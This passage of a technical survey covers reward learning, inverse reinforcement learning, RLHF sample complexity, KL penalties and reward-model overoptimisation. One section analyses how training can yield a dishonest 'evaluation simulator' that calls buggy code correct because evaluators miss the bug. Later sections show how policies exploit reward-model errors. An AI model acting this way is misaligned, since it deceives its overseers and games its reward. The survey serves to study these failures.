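Skalse's wider research agenda concerns what happens when a learned reward is only approximately right. The numerical difference between two reward functions can be a misleading measure of the error. The original and shaped rewards in the hall differ by up to 10 on a single step but rank all policies identically. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two reward functions that never differ by more than 0.004, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse wants a distance between reward functions that is small only when it is safe to optimise one in place of the other.

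The error he has studied most is a wrong model of how people's behaviour relates to their goals. Some mistakes of this kind do little damage. If judges are twice as consistent as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the learned differences in score are twice as large as they should be. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged and has the same effect as halving β.

Other mistakes are worse. A mouse with γ = 0.4 takes the crumb in the hall, although it values the cheese twice as much. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the cheese is worth at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1 crumbs. A patient robot that used this estimate to serve the mouse might bring it a crumb when it could have fetched the cheese. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes attempts to reduce such errors by adding known biases to the model by hand or by learning the model from data. According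 to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), eliminating them is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Skalse still thinks IRL is worth studying because recordings of behaviour are far more plentiful than explicit judgements. If a roughly correct model of people led to a roughly correct reward, that data would be very valuable.

### Goals and errors of reasoning

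In the hall, an impatient mouse that loves cheese behaves just like a patient mouse that prefers crumbs. We might tell the two apart by watching them elsewhere, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a person's behaviour alone would not reveal their preferences, even if we knew what they would do in every possible situation.

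We can describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function is compatible with π, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. A machine can't solve this problem simply by acting cautiously, because for any policy it adopts, some reward function gives that policy at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

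An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and show that some of the simplest pairs are useless:

- The planner always outputs π, and the reward is 0 everywhere. The person wants nothing.
- The planner maximises immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does. Every apparent mistake was intended.
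- The planner minimises immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does. The person always does the worst possible thing.

Each of these pairs takes only slightly more space to describe than π. No pair that produces π can take much less, because a short program can recover π by applying the planner to the reward. If the shortest description of π has a million bits, and converting π to one of these pairs or a pair back to π adds at most 200 bits, then these pairs need at most 1,000,200 bits and no pair that produces π needs fewer than 999,800.

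Any explanation can also be reversed. If −p is the planner that negates the reward and then applies p, the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) and is only slightly longer to describe. If someone seems to want to be healthy and mostly succeeds, their behaviour can therefore be explained about as simply by saying that they want to be ill and are nearly always wrong about how to achieve it.

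Further observation cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they all make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a companion post to the paper, points out that the relative probability of two such theories never changes. This does no harm in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions. But a machine meant to help someone has to know whether that person wants to be healthy or ill. The preference for short descriptions that Lattimore and Hutter defend for prediction therefore doesn't solve this problem.

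The argument depends on a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann require the language to have short programs for a few operations, such as negating a reward or finding the best action. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the submitted version (2018), a referee objected that these programs might add a lot of length, in which case a huge number of pairs would count as among the simplest. This is a fair criticism of the theorem's wording, but in ordinary languages the operations take a few lines of code, far less than a description of a human being.

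Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer than the useless ones, and they support this by pointing out how much it must contain. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to say by how much, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their minds when someone reorders the questions. The referee initially found the assumption unjustified but accepted the authors' explanation and raised the paper's score. If the conjecture is true, a sensible explanation that is 100 bits longer than a useless one starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit. Even if it is false, simplicity still can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because the argument about (−p,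 −R) does not use the conjecture.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the planner with no goal is still among the simplest explanations when the measure counts running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but probably not mixtures of them.

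Another referee made a more practical objection, that IRL methods often perform well without recovering the true reward. This is a good defence of these methods when a machine only has to match the expert, but doing better than the expert requires identifying which of the expert's actions were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding assumptions about what people want and how they reason, which they call *normative assumptions*. People often agree about each other's goals, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming that people do better than random choice at getting what they want would rule out the explanation that the person wants to be ill, but not the explanation that every mistake was intended, so further assumptions are necessary.

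Looking at how a decision was made can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent, because she wants the money. Another estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50 per cent, because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. The action is the same but the programs differ, and reading them requires knowing what their variables stand for, which is much harder in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

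### Honest answers and predicted verdicts

The same difficulty arises when people train an AI system to answer questions whose answers they cannot always check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable system to report what it believes, including about things the people asking cannot see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what.

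In the main example, a system answers questions about the weather. Sunshine Y affects measurements such as temperature and rainfall. The system receives these measurements and a question Q, then gives an answer D, which affects a training reward U. There is no arrow from Y to U because the developers have no direct record of sunshine on which to base the reward. A distribution shift changes how some of these variables behave, for example if the reports come from a hotter country or the wind gauge jams at zero.

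An agent, in this model, is a rule that assigns a policy to every possible shift. It is *robustly capable* if that policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every shift. An answer D = y is *honest* if

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every other value ŷ,

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. An agent that considers sun 60 per cent likely, and rain and fog 20 per cent each, is honest if it answers "sun", even if it is raining. A *truthful* answer must be correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two usually coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the right answer, provided that its answers affect nothing but its reward. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty too, but only if the evaluator knows which answers are true.

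Let E be the answer the evaluator believes to be correct, and let the reward be 1 if the agent's answer D equals E and 0 otherwise. An honest agent gives the most probable value of the true answer Y, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the most probable value of E. Suppose a system judges whether code is correct, and a human engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug 80 per cent of the time. When the system recognises such a bug, calling the code correct earns an average reward of 0.8 and calling it incorrect earns 0.2, so a robustly capable agent will give the dishonest answer. If the engineer overlooked the bug only 20 per cent of the time, honesty would earn more. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the training data contain predictable mistakes.

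The impossibility theorem concerns the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The honest agent and the simulator then earn the same reward throughout training because their answers are equally good. If the training method does not favour any one agent among those that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent.

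"May" here means that, for all the developers know, training could produce a simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this, and it would hold whether one training run in a billion produced a simulator or every run did. Which goal training tends to select depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

The formal theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training may return any agent with a perfect training record. It follows almost immediately that training may return a simulator. The assumption covers the training algorithm as well as the feedback. If developers could show that an algorithm always favours honest agents over simulators, the theorem would not apply, even if all the feedback was about behaviour. The informal conclusion is therefore somewhat broader than what Friedl and colleagues prove.

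A remedy has to drop at least one of the theorem's assumptions. Developers could try to make the evaluator reliable wherever people will use the system. Better instruments can do this for particular questions. For example, astronomers had only inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will become observable. Adding harder cases to the training data helps only if the evaluator judges them correctly, since predictable mistakes on those cases would reward the simulator. Developers could also give up certainty and aim for a small probability of dishonesty, which would require evidence about what training selects.

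The remaining option is to end the indifference with information about how the system arrives at its answers. *Interpretability* methods, which try to read a network's internal computations, might let developers reward a system for reporting what it believes. To do so, developers would have to know which internal variables represent sunshine and which represent the evaluator's opinion of it, as with the variables in Alice's program. The theorem assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. If a system has no variable that corresponds to a question, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

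## How many human judgements are enough

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, unlimited comparisons reveal the difference in score between any two responses to a prompt. With a finite number n of comparisons, a learner can only estimate these differences. How accurate the estimates must be depends on how developers use them, since a policy trained to get high scores tends to pick responses that the reward model overrates.

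### A small average error can hide a large one

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a simple case in which each response has d known features and its true score is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features are usually the numbers that feed into the last layer. The learner chooses the weights that make the recorded judgements most probable. Let E be its typical error about the lead of one response over another, computed as the root mean square over the n recorded pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

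E ≤ (c/κ) · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where c is a fixed constant. Four times as many judgements halve the bound, and twice as many features require about twice as many judgements.

The number κ is 1/(2 + exp(b) + exp(−b)), where b is the largest score that the hypothesis class allows. Raising b from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of judgements needed for the same bound by about 870. Judges nearly always agree when they compare an excellent response with a terrible one, so their verdicts give little information about how much better the excellent one is.

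A small E does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose an assistant has three responses, with true scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Judges compare A with B 9,999 times and C with B once. C wins its one comparison with probability 27 per cent. If it does, the weights that best explain the win give C the largest lead over B that the class allows, say 5. A policy that picks the highest learned score then picks C, whose true score is 2 below A's, so the expected loss is about 0.54. More comparisons of A with B do not reduce this loss. Yet E is only about 0.06, because the error of 6 affects only one of the 10,000 judgements.

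Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that such a failure can occur with only four possible responses. In their example, the policy that maximises the estimated score loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1.

The paper's remedy is a pessimistic learner, which finds all the weights that fit the data reasonably well and rates each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. After one lucky win, C's true score could still be far below A's, so the learner picks A. The pessimistic policy's loss is at most the bound on E times a factor that measures how well the recorded pairs represent the best policy. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Finding all these weights is impractical for a neural network, and the paper suggests that a KL penalty serves a similar purpose.

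Judges often rank several responses at once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and OpenAI's InstructGPT project treated such pairs as separate comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that this still leads to the right weights, but that modelling the whole ranking gives smaller errors when n is large.

### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

If the data come from the reference policy π₀, the most common measure of coverage for a policy π is the *coverage coefficient*

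C(π) = max π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y.

A small coefficient means good coverage. *Single-policy coverage* requires C to be small for one good policy, usually the best one, while *all-policy coverage* requires it to be small for every policy the learner might consider. Suppose π₀ gives the best response to each prompt 5 per cent of the time and the rarest response once in a million times. The policy that always gives the best response has a coefficient of 20. A policy that always gives the rarest response has a coefficient of a million, and all-policy coverage has to include that policy too. Pessimism is useful because it needs only single-policy coverage.

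These ratios don't account for what a learner can infer about one response from others with similar features. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) therefore also defines coverage in terms of reward functions. Its coefficient D² is the largest squared disagreement two candidate reward functions can have about a single response, divided by their average squared disagreement over the data. For comparisons, the paper first removes the unknown constant for each prompt. With d features, a well-chosen data-collecting policy brings D² down to about d, even if the number of possible responses is very large.

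### Why a KL penalty reduces the number

Developers usually train the policy with a KL penalty, so theorists now measure its shortfall with the penalty included. As Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, set it out, the policy comes from the estimated reward, but the shortfall uses the true one:

shortfall = J(π*) − J(π), where J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

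and π* is the policy with the highest J.

The penalty changes how an error in the scores affects the result. Suppose the reward model's estimate of the difference in score between two responses is off by 0.1. Without a penalty, the policy may pick the worse response and lose up to 0.1. An error ten times smaller makes the largest possible loss ten times smaller. With a penalty of weight β = 1, the policy only adjusts its probabilities. If the two responses are equally good and π₀ chooses between them equally often, the new policy picks the overrated one 52.5 per cent of the time, and the shortfall is about 0.00125. An error of 0.01 gives a shortfall of about 0.0000125, a hundred times smaller.

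Zhao and colleagues prove that the shortfall is in general at most

(1/β) · E[(r̂(x, y) − r(x, y))²],

where y comes from the policy that would be optimal for some mixture of r̂ and r. With good coverage, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, so reaching a shortfall of ε takes a number of judgements of order 1/ε. Earlier analyses bounded the shortfall by the error itself, which falls only as 1/√n, and so required order 1/ε².

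A lower bound connects the two rates. Let N be the number of reward functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within ε. For ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, every method needs, on some problem, at least a constant times

min( ln N / (βε), ln N / ε² )

judgements. The two expressions are equal when ε = β, so the penalty helps only if the developers want a shortfall smaller than β. With N = 1,000, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the first expression is about 69,000 and the second about 6.9 million. As β approaches zero, the first expression grows without limit and the ordinary rate applies again. The bound holds for ratings and for comparisons. The number that Zhao and colleagues prove sufficient for comparisons also has a factor exp(B), where B is the largest possible score.

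The method first gathers feedback on π₀'s responses until every estimated score is within about β of the truth. It then trains a policy on these estimates and gathers more feedback on that policy's responses. Apart from the factors for N and B, the total amount of feedback is of order D²/β² + 1/(βε). With D² = 1,000, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, each term is 100,000. If D² also multiplied the second term, as the coverage factor does in many earlier bounds, that term would be 100 million.

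This method requires new judgements partway through training. For a fixed data set, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a pessimistic method needs only order 1/ε judgements under single-policy coverage. It also shows that this much coverage is necessary, since for small ε the number of judgements must grow in proportion to C(π*). *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) assumes the same single-policy coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves order 1/ε when the two policies in the KL penalty are swapped.

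The penalty also slows the growth of regret for a learner that receives feedback as it acts. The learner's shortfall after t rounds is of order 1/t, so its regret over T rounds, which is the sum of these shortfalls, is of order 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, or about ln T. Without the penalty, regret is of order √T, as in bandit problems. For a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, although the constants multiplying them can differ greatly.

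### Greedy sampling

The first proofs of these rates used either pessimism or optimism, as in the UCB method for bandits. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, showed that neither is needed for the rate. Their learner fits a reward model to all the judgements so far and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that model were right. In each round it draws one response from this policy and one from π₀, asks a judge to compare them, and refits the model. Its regret is of order ln T, and a version for a fixed data set needs on the order of 1/ε judgements.

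This result differs from the example of the lucky response C because the KL penalty limits how far any policy the learner adopts can depart from π₀. If scores lie between 0 and 1, such a policy gives each response a probability between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its probability under π₀. With β = 1, a response that π₀ gives once in 20,000 times can rise to at most about once in 7,400, so one lucky win does little harm.

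With β = 0.1, however, the limit is a factor of 22,000, which gives almost no protection. The bounds reflect this. For a fixed data set and the Bradley–Terry model, the number of judgements that Wu, Yang and colleagues prove sufficient is

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C₀ · ln(N/δ) / ε,

where C₀ measures how well the data cover π₀ and is 1 if they match it exactly. With 1,000 reward functions, ε = δ = 0.01 and C₀ = 1, this is about 139,000 for β = 1 and about 90 trillion for β = 0.1. The second figure probably says more about the proof technique than about the method. In simulations with six possible actions and β = 1, greedy sampling learned about as fast as optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret.

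### The penalty is part of the target

None of these faster rates applies to reward alone. Suppose π₀ gives a response worth 1 half the time and a response worth 0 the other half. With β = 1, the policy with the best penalised value gives the better response only 73 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.27 lower than that of a policy that always gives the better response. More judgements would not close this gap, because the policy already has the best possible penalised value.

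Developers can reduce β, but then they need more judgements. Let p be the probability that π₀ gives the best response. A policy that always gives this response pays a penalty of β · ln(1/p), so a learner with a penalised shortfall of ε earns at most

ε + β · ln(1/p)

less than the best possible reward. To make the second term equal to ε, we set β = ε/ln(1/p). Putting this into ln N/(βε) gives ln N · ln(1/p)/ε², and the square has returned.

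Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the difference in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* when they compare their logarithmic regret with earlier results of order √T. The penalised measure is reasonable if closeness to π₀ is valuable in itself, for instance because π₀ writes fluently and the reward model cannot measure fluency. If the penalty is there only to make training stable, the faster rate applies to a quantity the developers were not trying to minimise.

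### Picking one good answer out of several

A system can also use judgements to pick one of several generated answers, without changing the policy π₀. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which classes of reward functions make this learnable. Each reward function labels every answer to every prompt as good or bad, and the true one, r, belongs to a known class R. For each of m training prompts, the learner sees k answers from π₀ with their correct labels. It then receives a new prompt with k unlabelled answers and must pick a good one. It should succeed on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new prompts, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data.

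The learner cannot succeed if all k answers are bad. Let γ, which earlier stood for the discount factor, now be the lowest probability that π₀ gives a good answer to a prompt. The probability that all k are bad is at most (1 − γ)ᵏ, which is at most exp(−γk). This is no more than ε if

k ≥ (1/γ) · ln(1/ε).

With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 5 · 4.61 = 23.03, so 24 candidates are enough. The full theorem replaces ε with ε/2 in this bound because the learner may also pick wrongly, which raises the number to 27.

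Hanneke and colleagues prove that the class R is learnable in this sense exactly when its *alignment dimension* is finite. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest set of triples that R *alignment-shatters*, or infinity if there is no largest one. Each triple consists of a prompt and two answers to it. R alignment-shatters a set of triples if, however we choose one answer from each triple, some reward function in R labels all the chosen answers good and all the others bad.

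There are 2ᵈ ways to choose one answer from each of d triples, and each way needs a different reward function. A class of 1,000 reward functions therefore has an alignment dimension of at most 9, because a dimension of 10 would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions.

The alignment dimension can be far smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose every question has two possible answers, a cautious one that is always acceptable and a bold one that may or may not be. If there are infinitely many questions and R contains every possible labelling of the bold answers, R has infinite VC dimension, but its alignment dimension is 0 because no reward function in R labels a cautious answer bad. Without any training data, the learner can pick the cautious answer whenever it is among the candidates and the bold one otherwise. Empirical risk minimisation can still fail, because it may return a reward function that labels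 the bold answer good for every new question.

Another example is evidence against fixing a yes/no reward function before seeing the candidates. Suppose each question has its own unknown length limit, and an answer is good if it is within the limit. If any candidate is good, the shortest one is, so picking it needs no training. To fix a yes/no reward function in advance, we would have to guess the limit for every new question. A numerical score that is higher for shorter answers would avoid this problem, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether numerical scores always would. Most reward models used in practice give numerical scores, so the example is weaker evidence against current methods than it first appears.

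Pessimism can fail too. Suppose the cautious answer is always good except on one unknown question, where the bold answer is good and the cautious one may be bad. For a new question, each answer is bad under at least one reward function that fits the data, so a pessimistic learner rejects both.

The method that works for every class of finite dimension learns to compare answers:

1. For each training prompt, pick two of its answers at random and keep the pair if exactly one is good.
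2. From these pairs, learn a *comparator*, a rule that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts which is the good one.
3. For a new prompt, compare every pair of candidates, give the winner of each comparison a point, and return a candidate with the most points.

Suppose the candidates include at least one good answer and B bad ones, and the comparator picks the good answer from every pair with one of each. Every good answer beats all the bad ones, so it scores at least B. A bad answer can beat only the other bad ones, so it scores at most B − 1. The tournament's winner is therefore good, however the comparator ranks two good answers or two bad ones.

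The comparator must be very accurate, though. With 27 candidates there are 351 pairs, and to keep the chance of any mistake below 0.005, the method needs an error rate of about 1 in 70,000 per pair. The number of training prompts that Hanneke and colleagues prove sufficient is a constant times

(k²/ε) · (d · ln²(dk/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

For k = 27, d = 9 and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 67 million before multiplying by the constant. If the class has only 1,000 reward functions, the counting argument for checklists gives a much smaller number. We treat each prompt with its 27 labelled answers as one example and pick any reward function that fits every example. About 2,300 prompts, or 62,000 labels, are then enough. The tournament is useful for infinite classes, where the counting argument does not apply.

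The proof that an infinite dimension prevents learning resembles the no-free-lunch argument. In it, π₀ chooses at random among the answers in a large set of alignment-shattered triples, and a coin toss decides which answer in each triple is good. The training data contain at most mk answers, so they reveal the result of the toss for at most mk triples. If there are at least 4mk² triples, then with probability at least 3/4 all the new candidates come from triples the learner has not seen, in which case its choice is right only half the time.

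### Learning from correct answers alone

Nirmit Joshi and colleagues studied a learner that sees one correct answer to each training prompt and no incorrect ones. As Hanneke and colleagues describe the result, the learned policy's rate of good answers falls short of the best possible rate by order ln|R|/m, where |R| is the number of reward functions in the class and m is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 reward functions, a shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to about 690 demonstrations, up to a constant factor.

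The learner keeps a weight for every reward function and answers according to their weighted total. Choosing a reward function that fits the data would not work, because a function that marks every answer as good fits any set of correct demonstrations. If the learner may give k answers and needs only one to be good, the rate improves to log|R|/m, with logarithms to base k + 1. For k = 24, the learner needs about a third as many demonstrations.

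The learner needs no labelled mistakes, but its demonstrators must always be right, and the result covers only finite classes. Hanneke and colleagues' selector also has a harder final task than the 24-answer version, because it must identify a good answer rather than just include one.

### When the premises fail

All these bounds assume that the class contains the true reward function, or at least the true preference probabilities. Suppose judges give bullet points a lead of 1 in factual answers and −1 in letters of condolence. If the only feature records whether a response has bullet points, no single weight is right for both. When 80 per cent of the training prompts are factual, judges prefer bullet points in 64 per cent of comparisons overall, so the learner gives them a lead of 0.57 everywhere, including in condolences. More judgements make this estimate more precise but do not correct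 the error.

The judges must also be consistent in the way the model assumes. Purely random mistakes are the easiest inconsistency to handle. Wu, Thareja and colleagues show that if each recorded verdict matches the intended one with a known probability α, and is otherwise reversed, n judgements are worth about (2α − 1)² · n correct ones. With α = 0.9, 100 judgements are worth about 64 correct ones, and with α = 0.6 only about 4.

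Disagreement between judges is harder to handle. Suppose a third of them rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can produce this pattern. The greedy method of Wu, Yang and colleagues also works without scores. It looks for a policy that does at least as well as any other when judges compare the two, with the KL penalty included. If π₀ gives the three responses equal probability, this policy chooses each a third of the time. The method still assumes that the preference probabilities stay fixed, so it does not protect against judges changing their standards after the developers have collected the data.

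Finally, the judgements must reflect what people want, and sample size doesn't affect whether they do. A million verdicts from an engineer who usually overlooks a certain kind of bug would still favour code with that bug. The bounds count the resulting error in the reward as zero, because they define the true reward by the judges' own choices.

Hanneke and colleagues point out that their yes/no labels match tasks where a program checks each answer. But a developer who can still run the checker on new problems can test all 24 candidates directly. A learned selector is therefore useful mainly where the check is expensive or needs reference solutions that exist only for the training problems.

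## Why an accurate reward model can still produce bad behaviour

Developers usually test a reward model on fresh judgements from the same source as its training data. Even if the model does very well on this test, the policy trained on it can behave badly. The test averages the model's errors over responses from π₀, so a large error on a rare response hardly affects the result. If the model overrates that response, optimisation can make it common.

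A reward model can overestimate quite ordinary behaviour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained on those scores can earn reward by apologising when nothing is wrong.

### An error on one response in 10,000

Suppose π₀ gives a certain bad response with probability 0.0001. The response's true reward is 0, but the reward model estimates it at 1. All other responses have a reward of 0.5, which the model estimates correctly. The mean squared error is 0.0001 · 1² = 0.0001, and a random sample of 1,000 responses has about a 90 per cent chance of not containing the bad one.

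The bad response's estimated reward is 0.5 higher than that of the others, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies that response's odds by exp(0.5/β).

| β | Probability of the bad response | Estimated average reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.507 | 0.493 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.844 | 0.156 |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

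Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 ruins the policy, even though the reward model is the same. The reward model's mean squared error on the new policy's responses is 0.69. Zhao and colleagues' bound on the shortfall still holds, because it averages the squared error over an optimised policy's responses rather than π₀'s.

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from π₀ and returns the one with the highest estimated reward, fails in the same way. It returns the bad response whenever that response is drawn, which happens with probability 0.1 per cent for N = 10 and 63 per cent for N = 10,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the best error this method can guarantee is of order ε^⅔, where ε² is the reward model's squared error. For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.05, ignoring constants.

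### When a low error is enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies this mismatch between error and regret in general. If the data give every possible behaviour some probability, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. To see why for single responses, let p be the probability of the rarest response in the data. If the average absolute error is ε, the errors on any two responses add up to at most ε/p. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward loses at most the overestimate of that response plus the underestimate of the best one, which together are at most ε/p.

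With p = 0.0001, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.00001. For a language model, the requirement is impossible to meet in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ different 200-token responses, so p is at most about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Suppose a bad policy's behaviour has a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can then overrate only that behaviour by up to 1 and make the bad policy optimal, while keeping its average error below ε.

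A KL penalty can make very rare mistakes harmless. In the example, the bad response gets at least half of the probability only if π₀ produces it with probability at least about exp(−0.5/β), which is 0.7 per cent for β = 0.1 and 0.005 per cent for β = 0.05. But this protection depends on the reward model scoring the bad response no higher than 1. If π₀ produces the bad response once in a million times and the model scores it 2, the mean squared error is only 0.000004, yet with β = 0.1 the policy produces the bad response 77 per cent of the time. Fluri and colleagues similarly find that an accurate reward model can still lead to bad behaviour under the penalties that developers use for language models.

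### What a measured score can hide

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a policy's measured score and its true one. To measure the score, developers draw n prompts, generate k responses to each, and average

r̂(x, y) − β · ℓ(x, y), where ℓ(x, y) = ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)).

The average of ℓ over the policy's responses is the KL divergence. A few responses can have extreme values of ℓ, so developers often *clip* it, replacing any value beyond ±τ with ±τ. The true score uses the true reward r and the unclipped ℓ. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy fixed in advance, the two scores differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most the sum of three terms:

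- **Sampling error:** (1 + 2βτ) · (√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nk)))
- **Reward shift error:** √(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error of r̂ on its training distribution)
- **Clipping error:** β · E|ℓ − clipped ℓ|

The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the data. For a single prompt it is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1, summed over all responses y.

The factor √(1 + χ²) measures coverage. It is the root mean square of the ratio π/π₀ over the data, whereas the coverage coefficient used earlier is the largest value of that ratio. The average error under π equals the average under π₀ of the error times π/π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of the error times the root mean square of the ratio, both taken under π₀.

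Suppose every prompt is like the one in the example, with β = 0.05, n = 10,000, k = 4, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05. The sampling error is at most 0.03. The chi-squared divergence is about 4,730, so the reward model's root-mean-square error of 0.01 is multiplied by about 69, giving 0.69. The bad response has ℓ = 8.8, so clipping at τ = 5 removes 3.8 of it, which adds 0.13 to the bound. These three terms sum to a bound of 0.85. The actual difference is nearly as large, at about 0.82, because the expected measured score is 0.69 and the expected true score is −0.13.

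The sampling error is the only term that shrinks with more prompts and responses, and the only one that changes when the developers choose the policy after looking at the evaluation data. The PAC-Bayes version of the bound replaces ln(4/δ) with KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(8/δ), where P is the prior over policies and Q the posterior, and averages the other two terms over Q. Choosing the best of 100 saved versions of a policy gives a KL(Q ‖ P) of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which raises the sampling error in the example from 0.03 to 0.05. A simple policy with a small KL(Q ‖ P) can therefore have a tight bound on its sampling error and still exploit the reward model.

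Tang and colleagues use the bound to advise on the clipping threshold and the number of responses per prompt. A low threshold reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error, and the best threshold clips a share of responses equal to twice the sum of the two square roots. In the example that share is 4.4 per cent, which requires raising τ to about 8.8. If a new prompt takes as many resources as another response to an old one, it is best to generate one response per prompt. If processing a prompt takes eight times the resources of generating a response, the formula gives four responses per prompt.

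The reward shift term is harder to use because we normally can't determine the mean squared error of r̂ from comparisons, and because χ² is infinite if the policy gives a response that π₀ never gives.

### Chi-squared and KL penalties

Both divergences depend on the ratio π/π₀. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. For the policy that gives the bad response 69 per cent of the time, KL is 5.7 nats and chi-squared is about 4,700. If the response were ten times rarer under π₀ and the policy gave it just as often, KL would rise only to 7.3 nats, but chi-squared would rise to about 47,000.

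Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward. They assume that the estimated and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the behaviour of a base policy, such as π₀. Let σ̂ and σ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over that behaviour. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

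(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in estimated reward)/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

We can apply this to the example only if the ordinary responses differ in quality. Suppose half of them are worth 0.4 and half 0.6, and the reward model estimates these values correctly. The correlation is then 0.995. With β = 0.1, the inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.68 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.71. With β = 0.05, the policy gives the bad response 37 per cent of the time. The inequality then allows a loss of up to 1.24 standard deviations, which matches the actual loss.

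The correlation ρ is hard to estimate. A sample of 1,000 responses would probably miss the bad one and give an estimate of exactly 1. The second term in the brackets would then be zero, and the inequality would imply that the whole estimated gain was real.

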